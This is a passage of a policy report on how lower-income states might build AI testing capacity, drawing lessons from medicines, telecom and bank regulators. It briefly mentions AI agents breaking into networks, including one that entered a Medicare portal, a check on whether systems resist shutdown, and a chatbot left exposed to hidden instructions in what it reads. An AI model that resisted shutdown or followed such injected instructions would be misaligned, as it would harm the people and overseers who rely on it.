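| Hacking | Skill against widely used software | Local software and the speed of repairs | Little on skill; owners of networks must check their exposure |
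| Fraud | The ability to write persuasively | Languages, payment services, trusted institutions | A good deal |
| Errors in a public service | General reasoning | Forms, records, dialects, the people served | Most of what an official needs to know |

Older evidence suggests that foreign tests are misleading for the risks in the lower half of the table. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026), a paper from the Eticas Foundation, which audits algorithms, identifies three academic audits of commercial face and speech recognition services in India. In all three, services that did well on Western benchmarks did much worse on Indian faces and voices. These services were narrow tools, not frontier models, but the cause, test data drawn from a different population, applies to both. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) similarly argues that to benefit from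 imported AI tools, countries must adapt them to local languages, institutions and data.

Fixing the foreign tests may be a reasonable alternative to setting up a national unit. Lending a few native speakers to a joint testing exercise costs far less, and the joint exercises have already covered Kiswahili, Hindi and Telugu. But it was Kenyan staff who wrote the fraud tasks that mention M-Pesa, and no one wrote similar tasks for Hausa or Amharic, which have tens of millions of speakers. A foreign institute works for its own government and will usually test for the risks that government fears. This is a reason to have people who can specify a test and check its results, but it doesn't show that every state needs its own laboratory.

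### How good a modest test has to be

Small teams can find serious faults in AI systems that are already in use. In 2021, Eticas audited Robot Laura, a system that warns Brazilian hospitals when a patient is likely to deteriorate. The auditors had 2,874 records from one hospital, showing the system's predictions and each patient's outcome. Among patients aged 18 to 39, the system's alerts were correct for 67.9% of the men it flagged but only 39.3% of the women. The system also missed a disproportionate share of the younger women in danger.

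Eticas then carried out thirteen lighter assessments in sub-Saharan Africa and the Asia-Pacific region between 2022 and 2026, on systems such as a landslide warning model in Rwanda and a chatbot for government services in Kenya. Galdon Clavell and Magaard report that small teams did all this work on modest budgets and found material risks in every system. The results are encouraging, but they are judging their own work and do not compare the assessments with later failures. None of the assessments tested what a frontier model can do at its best. They support modest testing of a model in a particular use, where testers can compare its answers with actual outcomes or a local expert's answers.

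A weak test can also be worse than none if officials trust it too readily. Between 2019 and 2020, Eticas audited a system in an unnamed Latin American country that scores 3.9 million children for risk. Its developers reported an area under the ROC curve of 0.94, meaning a 94% chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen child who was later separated from their family above a randomly chosen child who was not. But a caseworker needs to know what share of the separated children the system flags, which was 73%.

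In a group of 100,000 children, about 300 would be separated, since the rate is roughly 3 in 1,000. The system flags the top 5%, or 5,000 children, including about 219 of the 300. It misses the other 81, and more than 4,700 of its alerts concern children who will not be separated. The 0.94 is correct, but it doesn't measure the share of separations the system catches or the share of its alerts that are right, so a caseworker who treats the model as "94% accurate" will trust it too much.

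Suppose a ministry thinks there is a 30% chance that a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in the local language. Its small test would catch this fault half the time and never raises a false alarm. If the test finds nothing, the chance of a fault falls only to about 18% (0.15 divided by 0.85). If a test that catches the fault 90% of the time found nothing, the chance would fall to about 4%. Passing the small test is therefore some evidence that the chatbot is safe, but not enough to conclude that it is. If the small test does find the fault, the ministry can rely on that result as much as on one from a much larger institute, because the test never raises a false alarm.

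A modest unit is therefore much better at finding problems than at confirming that a system is safe. Its findings can justify delaying or restricting a system, or questioning the supplier closely, but a clean result should not be enough for a high-stakes approval. The risk of false assurance is greater when a certificate is required by law. New York City requires employers to commission annual bias audits of hiring software, and Galdon Clavell and Magaard report that fewer than 5% of covered employers published one. Those that did reported acceptable results, although a system can pass on average and still fail a specific group.

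The Forum suggests that testers take the inexpensive precautions of reporting results separately for each language and type of harm, and checking any automated scorer in each language before relying on it. Checking matters because the scorers in the agentic joint exercise usually erred towards rating a model as safe.

### What a government can do with a result

Governments outside the leading AI nations have written a great deal about general-purpose AI, but little of it is binding. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, by Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), reviews the laws, guidance, strategies and bills of nineteen countries and territories and the European Union, up to 30 July 2026. None of the twenty hosts a frontier developer. They found 382 relevant provisions in 101 documents, only 22% of them in binding law. About half of the jurisdictions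 had no binding provision of their own.

The law on testing is weaker still. Of 136 provisions on evaluation and verification, six are binding. Two of these apply to the company that built the model, one in the EU's AI Act and one in South Korea's 2025 Framework Act (the study's abstract mentions only the EU). Most of the documents specify a kind of test but not what would count as failing it. Eleven jurisdictions have a public evaluation body, but only the EU's AI Office can act on its findings.

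Schwab and colleagues chose their sample deliberately, and it includes only three lower-income states, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They also recorded legal powers without checking whether states have the staff to use them. Their results probably overstate what a typical lower-income state can do.

Anton Leicht, a critic whom Schwab and colleagues discuss at length, argues that states outside the leading AI nations cannot constrain frontier developers through domestic law and should concentrate on how people use the models. Schwab and colleagues find that most of these states already do. The states' rules mainly apply to those who buy, deploy or supervise AI within the country, and a domestic assessment is most likely to make a difference there.

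A government can refuse to buy an AI system without passing a new law. Japan has no binding law on general-purpose AI, but its 2026 guideline for ministries buying generative AI requires tests before release and again after a major model update. The Australian state of New South Wales requires its agencies to use an assessment framework that covers, among other things, whether a system can be shut down without resistance. With a local test, such buyers can set a pass mark that fits their own service. Procurement rules bind only firms that sell to the government, and a small buyer may find that no supplier accepts its terms. Development funders could strengthen that buyer's position by making independent evaluation a condition of their money, but Galdon Clavell and Magaard know of no major funder that does.

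Financial supervisors have more influence than their legal texts suggest. In 2026 the central bank of the United Arab Emirates issued guidance that calls for qualified outsiders to review the cybersecurity of banks' AI suppliers every year, and a bank that ignores it risks its licence. Schwab and colleagues count 55 guidance provisions backed by an enforcement power, 15 of them from four financial documents. A supervisor that found a chatbot giving bad loan advice in the local language could raise it at the next inspection, but could do nothing about the same chatbot in a clinic.

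**Conditions on deployment.** A government may also allow a system only for certain uses, or only with a human check. India's 2025 guidelines recommend human approval before an AI system takes a critical action on its own. A domestic test can show where such a condition is needed, for instance by finding that a service works in English but fails in Hindi. Enforcement is the weak point, since 56% of the 127 prohibitions in the study do not specify who would notice a breach. Bills in Kenya and Nigeria would impose binding duties on AI providers and have a regulator accredit auditors, but neither had passed by the end of July.

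A government needs hardly any legal authority to warn banks and utilities, and it may not need a domestic test either. The BIS, an organisation of central banks, notes that Anthropic's Mythos model went only to selected partners, so few outsiders could test it. A central bank without access could still pass on a foreign warning and tell banks which repairs to make first. *When machines attack* (2026), from the BIS's Financial Stability Institute, describes models that can find critical flaws and carry out complex attacks with less human expertise and time.

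Financial supervisors may struggle to keep up with the firms they oversee. Only two in ten supervisory authorities report advanced use of AI, and financial firms are adopting it at more than twice the authorities' rate, according to a Cambridge study described by PYMNTS. Wealth Professional's *Frontier AI is outpacing finance's defences, Watchdog chair warns G20* adds that many countries still lack rules for deploying advanced models.

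**Incident response.** The World Bank's *Trust by Design* (2026) lists new national computer incident response teams in Bangladesh, Bhutan, the Kyrgyz Republic and Sierra Leone, and an upgraded one in Rwanda. Testers who know how an agent typically breaks into a network could help such a team recognise an attack. But the team also has to be told about incidents, and Schwab and colleagues found no binding duty outside the EU for a model's provider to report a serious one. Many countries rely on older reporting rules, which apply only if personal data leaks, a service fails or money moves suspiciously. The Medicare breach may have triggered none of these. A faster report would not have prevented every delay, since emails and texts described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) show delays inside the Australian government as well.

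Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, could complain to OpenAI's chief executive in person, but few heads of government from lower-income states could expect the same attention. They may be able to use the EU's influence instead. Schwab and colleagues describe a proposal under which a country records serious incidents in the categories of the EU's code of practice and shares them with the AI Office. The office can demand information from developers and order them to reduce a risk or withdraw a model. Good local evidence would make a request for action harder to ignore. The country would still depend on an office that has its own priorities and, according to Schwab and colleagues, too few resources.

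All these levers depend on someone being able to respond. Galdon Clavell and Magaard observe that a landslide warning is only as useful as the state's ability to get it from a dashboard to a village. The same is true of a warning about a model. A government with no working incident team and no supervisor who visits banks should probably establish both before it sets up a testing unit.

### Systems already deciding welfare, credit and health care

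Galdon Clavell and Magaard object to the emphasis on frontier models. Latin American governments alone have at least 234 known algorithms in areas such as social protection, health, education and justice. They count fewer than twenty published independent audits and assessments of deployed systems in ten years across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia. They found no full published audit in sub-Saharan Africa, Southeast Asia or the Caribbean. They argue that AI safety institutes will not fill this gap because their mandates do not include monitoring systems in use. Most poorer countries also lack the other layers of scrutiny that richer countries have beneath these institutes.

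The harm they describe is already happening. The child-welfare system gave higher scores to children with less educated parents and from poorer municipalities. It scored 16- and 17-year-olds every month, although its developers had left that age group out of the training data. Eticas delivered its report in March 2020, but the institutions that commissioned it never published it. In Buenos Aires, the authorities used a facial recognition system meant for finding fugitives to run searches on more than 15,000 people who were not on the fugitive list, and a court declared the system unconstitutional. According to the World Bank, lenders in Africa now use AI to score people who have no formal credit history. A bad score could keep someone from getting a loan.

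The critics have an interest in the answer. Galdon Clavell is president of an international association of algorithmic auditors, and the paper includes an appeal to funders to pay for more audits. Much of the evidence also comes from Eticas's own work, including two reports that outsiders cannot read. But even five times as many published audits as they counted would be very few compared with the number of systems in use. If a country has only three auditors and a ministry that already ranks children by algorithm, it is hard to justify having those auditors work on a new hacking benchmark first.

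Their argument applies less widely than they claim, because an audit of the systems a state uses does not cover models that other people use against it. Such an audit would not have covered the agent that entered the Medicare portal. Frontier models and deployed systems are also becoming harder to separate. In May 2026, Anthropic and the Gates Foundation announced a $200 million partnership for health, education and economic programmes in low- and middle-income countries, which includes credits for using Anthropic's models. Galdon Clavell and Magaard warn that many public services could come to depend on a single company's model. A fault in that model would then appear in all of them at once.

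Staff who assess AI systems used locally could also do part of the work of testing frontier models' safeguards. Eticas assessed a platform that uses a language model to give farming advice in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar. Its developers had checked the answers against prepared questions but had no structured defence against hidden instructions in the material the model reads. Someone who can test for that weakness, write realistic questions in Kiswahili and judge the answers can already do much of what a frontier safeguard test requires.

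Other skills do not carry over. The child-welfare auditors had to work with 280 variables from seven administrative sources and understand how caseworkers used the scores, while advanced hacking tests need security engineers and a sealed network. A small unit that tries to test every new model will never have time to audit the welfare ministry's systems, because developers release models far more often than ministries replace their systems. It would do better to start with public services that run on frontier models, where one set of tests can show both how the service treats people and how the model behaves in their language.

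## Technical expertise in medicines, telecom and financial regulators

A lower-income state would have to find specialists, pay them and keep them once they had learned the job to set up even a small unit of this kind. Medicines, telecom and banking regulators in these states have faced the same problem for decades, and some have handled it much better than others. Medicines regulators are the easiest to compare because the World Health Organization (WHO) grades them on a single scale.

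### How WHO grades medicines regulators

WHO's Global Benchmarking Tool covers all of medicines regulation: approving products, licensing and inspecting manufacturers, testing samples, looking for bad products on the market, collecting reports of side effects and overseeing clinical trials. An agency can grade itself, but the higher levels require assessment by a WHO-led team. The agency also gets a development plan listing the gaps it must close. Ghana's agency had to meet 267 benchmarks, with supporting documents, to reach level 3, according to Graphic Online's *WHO lists FDA Ghana 2nd African regulator to attain Level 3*.

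| Maturity level | Meaning | Authorities in WHO's African Region, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Some elements of a regulatory system exist | 37 |
| 2 | The system is evolving and performs some essential functions | 1 |
| 3 | The system is stable, well-functioning and integrated | 7 |
| 4 | The system is advanced and keeps improving | 0 |

These counts come from the WHO Regional Office for Africa's *Progress report on the implementation of the Regional strategy on regulation* (2025), which had no data for two of the region's 47 countries. Ethiopia rose to level 3 later in 2025 and Mozambique in August 2026. With Egypt, which WHO places in a different region, ten African countries are at level 3, according to WebWire's *Mozambique strengthens regulation of medicines and imported vaccines, boosting health protection*. Nearly all ten are lower-income states. WHO wants at least 15 authorities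 in its African Region at level 3 by 2035, six more than now.

WHO's *Department of Regulation and Prequalification* (2026) counted 19 countries worldwide at level 3 or 4 in December 2025. WHO (2026) announced that Kazakhstan reached level 3 in April 2026, so with Mozambique the total is probably 21. This excludes most rich countries, whose agencies WHO lists under a separate scheme for "WHO Listed Authorities". The December figure rises to 62 if it includes them and agencies still moving into that scheme. Guzman and Petri-Hidalgo (2026) explain in *A Road Map for Strengthening and Diversifying Regulatory Pathways in Africa* that listed authorities meet a higher standard, while an agency at level 3 may be strong in one function and weaker in another.

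A maturity level describes what an agency can do but is a poor guide to how many experts it has or how large their backlog is. In the African Region, 46 of the 47 countries can assess the quality of a medicine, but only 25 regularly check all kinds of medical products once they are on sale. WHO collected 1,700 samples there in 2019 and 2020 and fully tested 437 antibiotics and antimalarials, of which 190 had quality problems. The 437 may not represent the whole market, but the problem is clearly large. Registering new products has also been slow, historically taking an average of four to seven years in sub-Saharan Africa, against six to twelve months in high-income countries, according to Guzman and Petri-Hidalgo.

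Outside help for regulators is shrinking. WHO can draw on 278 trained assessors from national agencies for its benchmarking work, but its own regulation department lost 35 experienced staff in 2025, a year of deep aid cuts.

### Ghana's rise to level 3

Ghana's Food and Drugs Authority reached level 3 in 2020. FDA Ghana's *Pioneering Progress* reports 587 staff in 2016 and 1,186 in December 2024. (It calls this growth of 202%, but the number roughly doubled.) Most of these staff do not assess medicines, because the authority also regulates food, cosmetics, tobacco and household chemicals, and it has offices in 12 of the country's 16 regions and staff at ports and border posts.

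The group that judges the scientific evidence on new products is tiny by comparison. *Evaluation of good review practices at the Food and Drugs Authority*, by Owusu-Asante, Darko and colleagues, reports a survey of the authority's assessors in which 27 of 30 took part. So about 30 people did the central technical work for a country of some 31 million.

The assessors had plenty of practice. The authority reports 7,242 new pharmaceutical products on the market between 2017 and 2024, about 900 a year. If the number of assessors stayed near thirty, that is about thirty products per assessor each year. Many were presumably generics, copies of medicines whose risks other regulators already understood, so an assessor would soon have learned what a normal application looks like and where applicants tend to cut corners.

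The authority charges companies fees, but in 2017 it could keep only 33% of them. The government raised the share to 50% in 2018 and to about 70% from 2020, when the authority also began charging importers by the value of their shipments. The amount it kept rose from 16.5 million cedis in 2017 to 30.9 million in 2019 and 137 million in 2023. High inflation accounts for only part of that rise. *FDA needs more empowerment to do its work*, an opinion article by Alormasor that cites parliament's health committee, says the fees cover staff pay, running costs and equipment.

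Most of the extra money arrived after Ghana had reached level 3, so it cannot explain how Ghana got there, though the increase in 2018 may have helped. More plausibly, a modest but growing income helped the authority qualify, and its better reputation and new fees then raised its income further.

Ghana's Food and Drugs Authority has held ISO 9001 certification for quality management since 2017. *Evaluation of the Food and Drugs Authority, Ghana Regulatory Review Process* found guidelines, written procedures and review templates in place. These let a new assessor work in the same way as an experienced one, and they preserve some of an assessor's knowledge after that person leaves. The authority's laboratory had 26 accredited tests in 2016 and 63 in 2024. Its medicines section gained WHO approval in 2022, the first in West and Central Africa to do so.

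In 2023, partners helped train groups of 20 officers in courses of two or three weeks on each main part of a medicine application: manufacturing quality, laboratory and animal studies, and clinical trials. The authority itself has since trained more than 225 people from over 24 African countries.

The authority still had staffing problems after reaching Level 3. More than 45 highly trained staff resigned in five years, which the authority blames on uncompetitive pay. Its chief executive, Delese Darko, now heads the African Medicines Agency. By the third quarter of 2024, the authority had missed an estimated 4,089 inspections for lack of vehicles, and more than 15,000 facilities of all kinds remained uninspected. Inspectors were using ride-hailing apps to reach some of the facilities they did inspect. Approval times for new active substances rose from 84 days in 2019 to 355 in 2021 but stayed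 within the authority's targets. The evaluation attributes the increase to the pandemic.

This is largely the authority's own account, written as its board's term was ending. But it mentions the ride-hailing apps, which the board would probably have left out if it had only wanted to look good.

### Telecom regulators in small markets

Telecom regulation has no equivalent of the WHO tool. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for the sector, surveys regulators and uses their answers in its ICT Regulatory Tracker. The tracker scores each country on 50 indicators covering the regulator, its mandate, the rules it applies and the framework for competition. The indicators on the regulator include whether it is separate from the ministry, can impose penalties, consults the public and has more than one source of income. They do not include how many engineers or economists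 it employs, so a country can score well even if its regulator has very few of either. Comparable figures on specialist staff are scarce.

Jon Stern's *Electricity and telecommunications regulatory institutions in small and developing countries* (2000) treats this shortage of skilled people as a central problem. Much of a regulator's work costs about the same whatever the size of the country. Suppose two mobile companies disagree about what one should pay the other for delivering a call. The regulator needs an economist to model the network's costs, an accountant to check the companies' books, an engineer who knows which equipment the network needs, and a lawyer to defend the decision in court. A country with 500,000 people needs the same four specialists as a country with 50 million, but spreads their salaries over a hundredth of the customers.

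Stern considers ways to economise, such as putting several utilities under one regulator, hiring consultants and sharing expertise with neighbouring countries. A combined regulator can use the same economist for electricity and telephones. Consultants can build the cost model, but they take much of what they learned with them when they leave, and the agency still needs someone who can judge the model's quality.

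Regulators often have more trouble with staffing than with funding. Telecom regulators commonly get their money from licence fees, radio spectrum charges or a levy on operators' revenue. This income grows with the industry and does not depend on a yearly budget vote, but a finance ministry may claim any surplus.

Three studies link better telecom regulation to better networks. Scott Wallsten's *An Econometric Analysis of Telecom Competition, Privatization, and Regulation in Africa and Latin America* (2001) used data on 30 countries from 1984 to 1997 and found that competition was associated with more telephone lines per person and lower prices. Privatisation alone brought few benefits, but it did better where there was a separate regulator. Luis Gutiérrez (2003) scored the quality of regulation in Latin American and Caribbean countries and found that better regulation was associated with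 larger and more efficient networks, even after accounting for the possibility that network growth changes how governments regulate. Federica Maiorano and Jon Stern (2007) found a positive link between regulatory institutions and mobile phone use in 30 low- and middle-income countries between 1990 and 2004.

Studies of this kind typically compare each country with itself over time, which removes the effect of fixed differences such as geography or colonial history. They can less easily separate the effect of a new regulator from that of other changes in the same years. Governments often set up a regulator while they were selling the state telecom company, admitting competitors and trying to attract investors. Mobile phones were also becoming cheaper everywhere. A reforming government might therefore have had faster network growth even with a mediocre regulator.

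The studies also measure regulators mainly by their legal features, such as separation from the ministry, so they provide very little evidence on whether a regulator with ten good economists does better than one with two. John Cubbin and Jon Stern (2006) come closer to measuring expertise in a study of electricity in 28 developing economies. They found that the link between regulation and generating capacity grew stronger as a regulator gained years of experience. This is consistent with regulators learning by doing, although an older regulator may also have gained investors' trust simply by surviving.

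### Bank supervisors and the Basel rules

The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors mostly from large economies, publishes 29 Core Principles for supervising banks. Assessors from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank grade a country on each principle as compliant, largely compliant, materially non-compliant or non-compliant.

Principle 2 requires a bank supervisor to have operational independence, public accountability, legal protection for staff who act in good faith, and enough resources. It is unusually specific about resources. A supervisor should have enough people, with skills that match the risks of the banks it oversees, and salary scales that attract and keep them. It also needs money for training, technology, travel and outside experts, and should review its staff's skills every year. A government planning an AI unit could copy this list almost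 unchanged.

*Strengthening Bank Regulation and Supervision* (Dordevic, Ferreira and colleagues, 2021), a review of IMF and World Bank assessments, lists lack of independence and resources among the persistent weaknesses of bank supervisors. *The Making of Good Supervision* (Viñals, Fiechter and colleagues, 2010), an IMF paper, distinguishes the ability to act from the will to act. For example, a supervisor may have excellent analysts who know that a bank is failing, but a governor who is afraid to close it because the owner is a friend of the president.

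It is surprisingly hard to show that good grades make banks safer. Asli Demirgüç-Kunt and Enrica Detragiache, in *Basel Core Principles and Bank Soundness* (2011), compared compliance grades with the soundness of more than 3,000 banks in 86 countries. They measured soundness by the Z-score:

Z = (return on assets + capital ÷ assets) ÷ standard deviation of the return on assets

A bank's Z-score is the number of standard deviations its return on assets would have to fall below normal to wipe out its capital. A bank that normally earns 1% on its assets, with capital worth 9% of its assets and a standard deviation of returns of 2 percentage points, has a Z-score of 5. Demirgüç-Kunt and Detragiache found no robust relationship between this score and compliance, either overall or for particular groups of principles. This suggests that a high compliance grade is poor evidence of what a supervisor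 achieves. It does not prove that supervision is useless, because the Z-score is a rough measure and countries with fragile banks may try harder to comply.

The Basel Committee's rules on how much capital a bank must hold against its loans show how regulatory choices can worsen a shortage of experts. Basel I, from 1988, sorted loans into a few classes with fixed weights, so a supervisor could check the result with a calculator. Basel II, from 2004, let banks use either a standardised method, which relies partly on credit ratings, or their own statistical models. Few companies in most poorer countries have a credit rating, so the standardised method adds less there than intended. To approve a bank's own model, a supervisor needs statisticians who can tell whether the bank has designed it to make its loans look safer than they are. Basel III added further requirements after the 2008 financial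 crisis.

The Basel Committee wrote these rules for large international banks and cannot oblige other countries to adopt them, but many poorer countries have adopted at least some of them. *The Political Economy of Bank Regulation in Developing Countries* (2020), edited by Emily Jones, examines why in ten countries and the West African monetary union. Politicians wanted to reassure foreign investors, supervisors met colleagues from other countries who regarded the Basel rules as best practice, and local banks that hoped to open branches abroad wanted a home supervisor with a good reputation. Any of these reasons could lead a country to adopt rules that did not suit its banks.

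The case studies also include Angola and Vietnam, where authorities adopted rules on paper without fully enforcing them. Ethiopia, which was less interested in foreign finance, largely stayed with simpler rules. Case studies cannot show how common each pattern is, but together they make the motive clear enough. Authorities gain recognition abroad as soon as they adopt a complicated rule, but their staff must then work for years to apply it.

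### Why more experts may not be enough

*Toward a Theory of Regulation for Developing Countries* (2009), by Antonio Estache and Liam Wren-Lewis, gives a more general account that builds on the work of the French economist Jean-Jacques Laffont. It identifies four common limits on utility regulators in poorer countries. A regulator with limited capacity lacks the staff, money or information to do its job. A government with limited commitment cannot convince a company that it will keep its promises. Where accountability is limited, officials can serve themselves or the company without being caught. A state with limited fiscal efficiency finds it costly to raise taxes, so it struggles to subsidise services for people who cannot afford them.

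The remedies for these limits conflict. In a simplified version of the underlying model, a regulator pays a company

payment = F + (1 − b) × C

where F is a fixed sum, C is the cost that the company reports, and b is a number between 0 and 1. If b is 0, the company gets its costs back and has no reason to save. If b is 1, it gets a fixed price and keeps whatever it saves.

A regulator with few accountants cannot check C, so a company that could do the job for 80 may report 100. This favors a high b, which makes the reported cost matter less. But if the regulator sets b at 1 and F at 100, the company keeps 20 and would gladly share some of it with an official who agrees not to mention that 80 would have been enough. This risk favors a low b where officials are hard to hold to account. A high b also makes it harder for a government to commit to the contract, because it may break the contract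 when it sees the company making large profits. Advice that is right for a country short of accountants can therefore be wrong for a country with corrupt officials, and many countries have both problems.

Hiring specialists relaxes only the first limit. Independence from ministers may help with commitment, but it can weaken accountability if nobody else oversees the agency. The theory concerns companies that build networks and collect tariffs, so its formulas do not apply to testing AI models, but its warning about capacity does. A testing unit with ten good engineers would gain little from an eleventh if its minister could suppress any report that embarrassed a supplier.

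In *Building State Capability* (2017), Matt Andrews, Lant Pritchett and Michael Woolcock explain why such an agency may look fine from outside. They describe "isomorphic mimicry", in which an organisation adopts the outward form of a successful one without its function. A government passes a model law, opens an office and appoints a board, and donors reward it for these visible steps, so the agency has less reason to learn the job. They also warn against giving a new organisation more work than it can handle, because its staff will probably do the work only superficially.

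Much of their evidence consists of cases, and it is easy to call a reform mimicry after it has failed. Copying can also be a sensible first step. Ghana's review templates and written procedures closely resemble those of richer agencies, and Ghana's assessors evidently use them. It matters whether anyone checks the work as well as the paperwork. The WHO tool checks the work better than the ITU tracker does because WHO's assessors look for evidence that an agency performs each function, and they may come back. WHO assessed South Africa again before letting it keep level 3 for vaccines in 2026.

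### Income, pay and practice

Three factors might explain the differences between agencies: income that the finance ministry cannot easily take away, pay above civil-service scales, and repeated work on similar cases.

Medicines regulators provide good evidence on protected income. *Expanding global access to essential medicines* (Roth, Bempong and colleagues, 2018) compared how 14 of them were funded. Australia, the Netherlands and Zimbabwe relied on user fees alone. Six others, including Ghana and Ethiopia, combined fees with government money. The remaining five relied on government money, either alone or with donor funding. In Argentina and Papua New Guinea, the fees went to the central budget.

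In 1997, Zimbabwe's regulator gained the right to fund itself from fees, and it is now at level 3. To do this, it had to write financial procedures, hire and train its own finance staff, and set fees that would cover its costs without driving manufacturers away. Because money remained tight, it prioritized tasks by risk. It had the power to regulate all medical devices but started with condoms in 2005 and gloves in 2006, when HIV was the country's most urgent health problem.

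Indonesia doesn't fit this explanation well. Roth and colleagues list its regulator as government-funded, with minimal fees, yet WHO made it a listed authority in 2025. Its head ranks as a minister and reports to the president, which may protect its budget as well as fees would. So a steady income seems to matter more than its source, and fees are perhaps the most practical way to get one where government funding is unreliable. But an agency that relies on fees depends on the companies it regulates, and Roth and colleagues note that many regulators in poorer countries charge arbitrary fees that don't cover the cost of their work.

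Telecom regulators and central banks often have their own income, yet both sectors have had weak or timid agencies. Protected income allows an agency to hire staff, but does not ensure that it hires the right people or lets them speak.

Pay seems to affect how long experts stay more than whether an agency can improve. Central banks can usually pay more than ministries, as can some telecom regulators. Ghana's medicines authority has less freedom to set pay, yet it reached level 3. It used its fees to add allowances for accommodation, clothing and motivation, but its new conditions of service still needed approval from the national wages commission and the finance ministry.

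This restraint also led the authority to lose 45 highly trained people in five years. That is a low rate, less than 1% of the staff per year, but if only a third of them had been medicine assessors, the authority would have lost 15 people from a group of about thirty. The authority adds that low pay leaves the remaining staff "vulnerable to compromise", meaning bribery.

Repeated work may explain the most about regulators' technical skill, though it gets less attention than money. A medicines assessor sees dozens of similar applications. A bank supervisor receives the same returns from the same banks several times a year and can compare each with the last. A telecom regulator may hold a spectrum auction or a full review of call charges only once in several years, and by then the people who ran the last one may have left. This helps explain why small telecom regulators turn to consultants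 for such work.

The Basel rules fit this pattern too. A supervisor in a small country may check loan classifications every month but see only one or two banks' risk models in a decade. Whatever their salaries, the same staff can be good at checking classifications and unable to assess a model. The electricity study's finding on experience also fits. None of this evidence comes from a controlled test, and agencies with many applications also tend to be in larger markets, collect more fees and attract more help from donors, so the three explanations are hard to separate.

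I think ranking funding, practice and pay by importance would oversimplify the evidence. An agency needs funding to recruit people, its recruits need practice to become experts, and it needs to pay them decently to keep them long enough to benefit from their expertise.

### Where AI testing differs

An AI unit would begin with a disadvantage on each count.

| | Medicines | Telecom | Banking | AI testing |
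|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely income | Application and import fees | Licence and spectrum fees, levies | Central bank income or levies on banks | Government budget or grants |
| Main rivals for staff | Drug companies, international bodies | Operators, consultancies | Banks | AI companies, often foreign |
| Regular cases | Hundreds of applications a year | A few large decisions, routine licences | Continuous returns and inspections | None unless the state creates them |
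| How long knowledge lasts | Often decades | Years | Years | Sometimes months |

Knowledge of medicines stays useful for a long time. A generic malaria tablet contains the same active ingredient as it did when the assessor was a student, and its known risks change little. If AI systems keep improving at the pace the UK institute has measured on cyber tasks, a set of AI tests may become too easy before a new recruit has learned to run it. Some skills remain useful for longer, such as designing a fair comparison, reading a transcript carefully or knowing how local fraudsters work. A small unit should probably recruit for these skills and expect to replace its tools often.

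An AI evaluation unit also faces wider competition for staff than a financial regulator does. A bank supervisor in Accra competes mainly with local banks, but an engineer who has learned to test frontier models can work for a foreign company, perhaps without leaving home. Exempting the unit from civil-service pay scales would narrow the pay gap, but no lower-income government will match what the leading developers pay. The unit might do better to plan for people to leave after two or three years and make sure it retains their methods.

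The lack of applications is the most serious difference because it causes many of the others. A company that wants to sell a medicine in Ghana must apply, pay a fee and submit evidence from trials and laboratory studies it has already paid for. The assessor checks whether that evidence supports the company's claims, which is how thirty people can deal with hundreds of products a year. The developer of a chatbot can usually offer it in Ghana without asking for approval, so the unit receives no file and no fee. It must decide what to examine and then produce much of the evidence, which takes far more work than checking someone else's.

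A government could generate regular cases for review in areas it already partly controls. If ministries had to send the unit a supplier's test results before buying an AI system, its staff would read many similar files and learn which claims to doubt. Bank supervisors could set the same requirement for AI systems that banks buy. There would be few cases at first, and suppliers might send marketing brochures instead of evidence. But staff would gain useful practice by rejecting these, and later suppliers would know what to send.

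## How regulators rely on assessments made in other countries

A regulator can save still more work if an agency it trusts has already checked the company's evidence. Before the European Medicines Agency (EMA) approves an HIV drug, its assessors write long reports on how the company makes the drug, what the trials showed and which claims they doubted. An assessor in Zambia who can read those reports need not repeat the work but must still decide how far to trust it.

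### Work-sharing, reliance and recognition

WHO's *Good reliance practices in the regulation of medical products* (2021) defines work-sharing as one of three ways for regulators to use each other's work. Two or more regulators divide up a task, and each then makes its own decision. For example, one might assess how a company makes a drug while another assesses the clinical trials. Australia, Britain, Canada, Singapore and Switzerland share work this way through the Access Consortium.

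A regulator practises reliance when it "takes into account and gives significant weight to" someone else's assessment but still makes its own decision. Under recognition, it accepts another regulator's decision without a fresh assessment. WHO treats recognition as a more formal type of reliance that usually needs binding law. Mexico recognises approvals from certain foreign regulators without requiring recognition in return, whereas EU members recognise each other's approvals.

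Suppose Zambia receives an application for a drug that Switzerland has approved. Under recognition, Zambian officials would confirm that the drug is the one Switzerland approved and register it. Under reliance, they would also read the Swiss report and ask whether its conclusions hold in Zambia, where the tablets may spend months in a hot storeroom and patients may take them with other medicines.

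A regulator that relies on a foreign assessment remains responsible for its own decision. If Zambia's regulator approves a drug based on a Swiss assessment and the drug harms people in Zambia, the Swiss assessment does not excuse the regulator. It therefore needs people who are competent to disagree with the foreign report, and for this reason WHO expects regulators to involve senior staff when they rely on one. WHO also asks regulators to publish a list of the authorities they rely on and their criteria for choosing them.

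WHO recommends that regulators rely on the original assessment, though it accepts that they may sometimes use a decision that was itself based on another regulator's. Such chains can make a drug seem more thoroughly assessed than it was. If Malawi's regulator relied on Zambia's, which had relied on Switzerland's, the drug would have three approvals but only one full assessment.

### The collaborative procedure, step by step

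WHO's *Collaborative procedure in the assessment and accelerated national registration of pharmaceutical products* (2018) describes how national regulators can rely on a "stringent" regulator's assessment of a medicine it has already approved. Stringent regulators are a fixed group of agencies, mostly from rich countries, that includes the EMA and the regulators of the United States, Japan, Canada and Switzerland.

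The company must first consent to sharing the assessment reports, because they contain trade secrets, and ask the stringent regulator for permission to share them. The receiving regulator signs a confidentiality agreement and can still decline to use the procedure for any particular product. Everyone takes part voluntarily, and the company chooses where to apply, so a country with a small market may wait a long time for an application.

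The receiving regulator then gets the full assessment and inspection reports. WHO considers the public versions not detailed enough to support a decision. If part of a report is redacted, the regulator must be told what kind of information is missing.

Next, the company has to show that the product is the same as the one the stringent regulator approved. It must have the same formula, specifications and essential product information, such as the dose, warnings and shelf life, but the brand name and the language of the leaflet may differ. It must also come from the same building or production unit in the same factory. The company may add a second factory only if the stringent regulator approved that factory for this product. The company summarises the key facts about quality in a standard document, which the stringent regulator checks.

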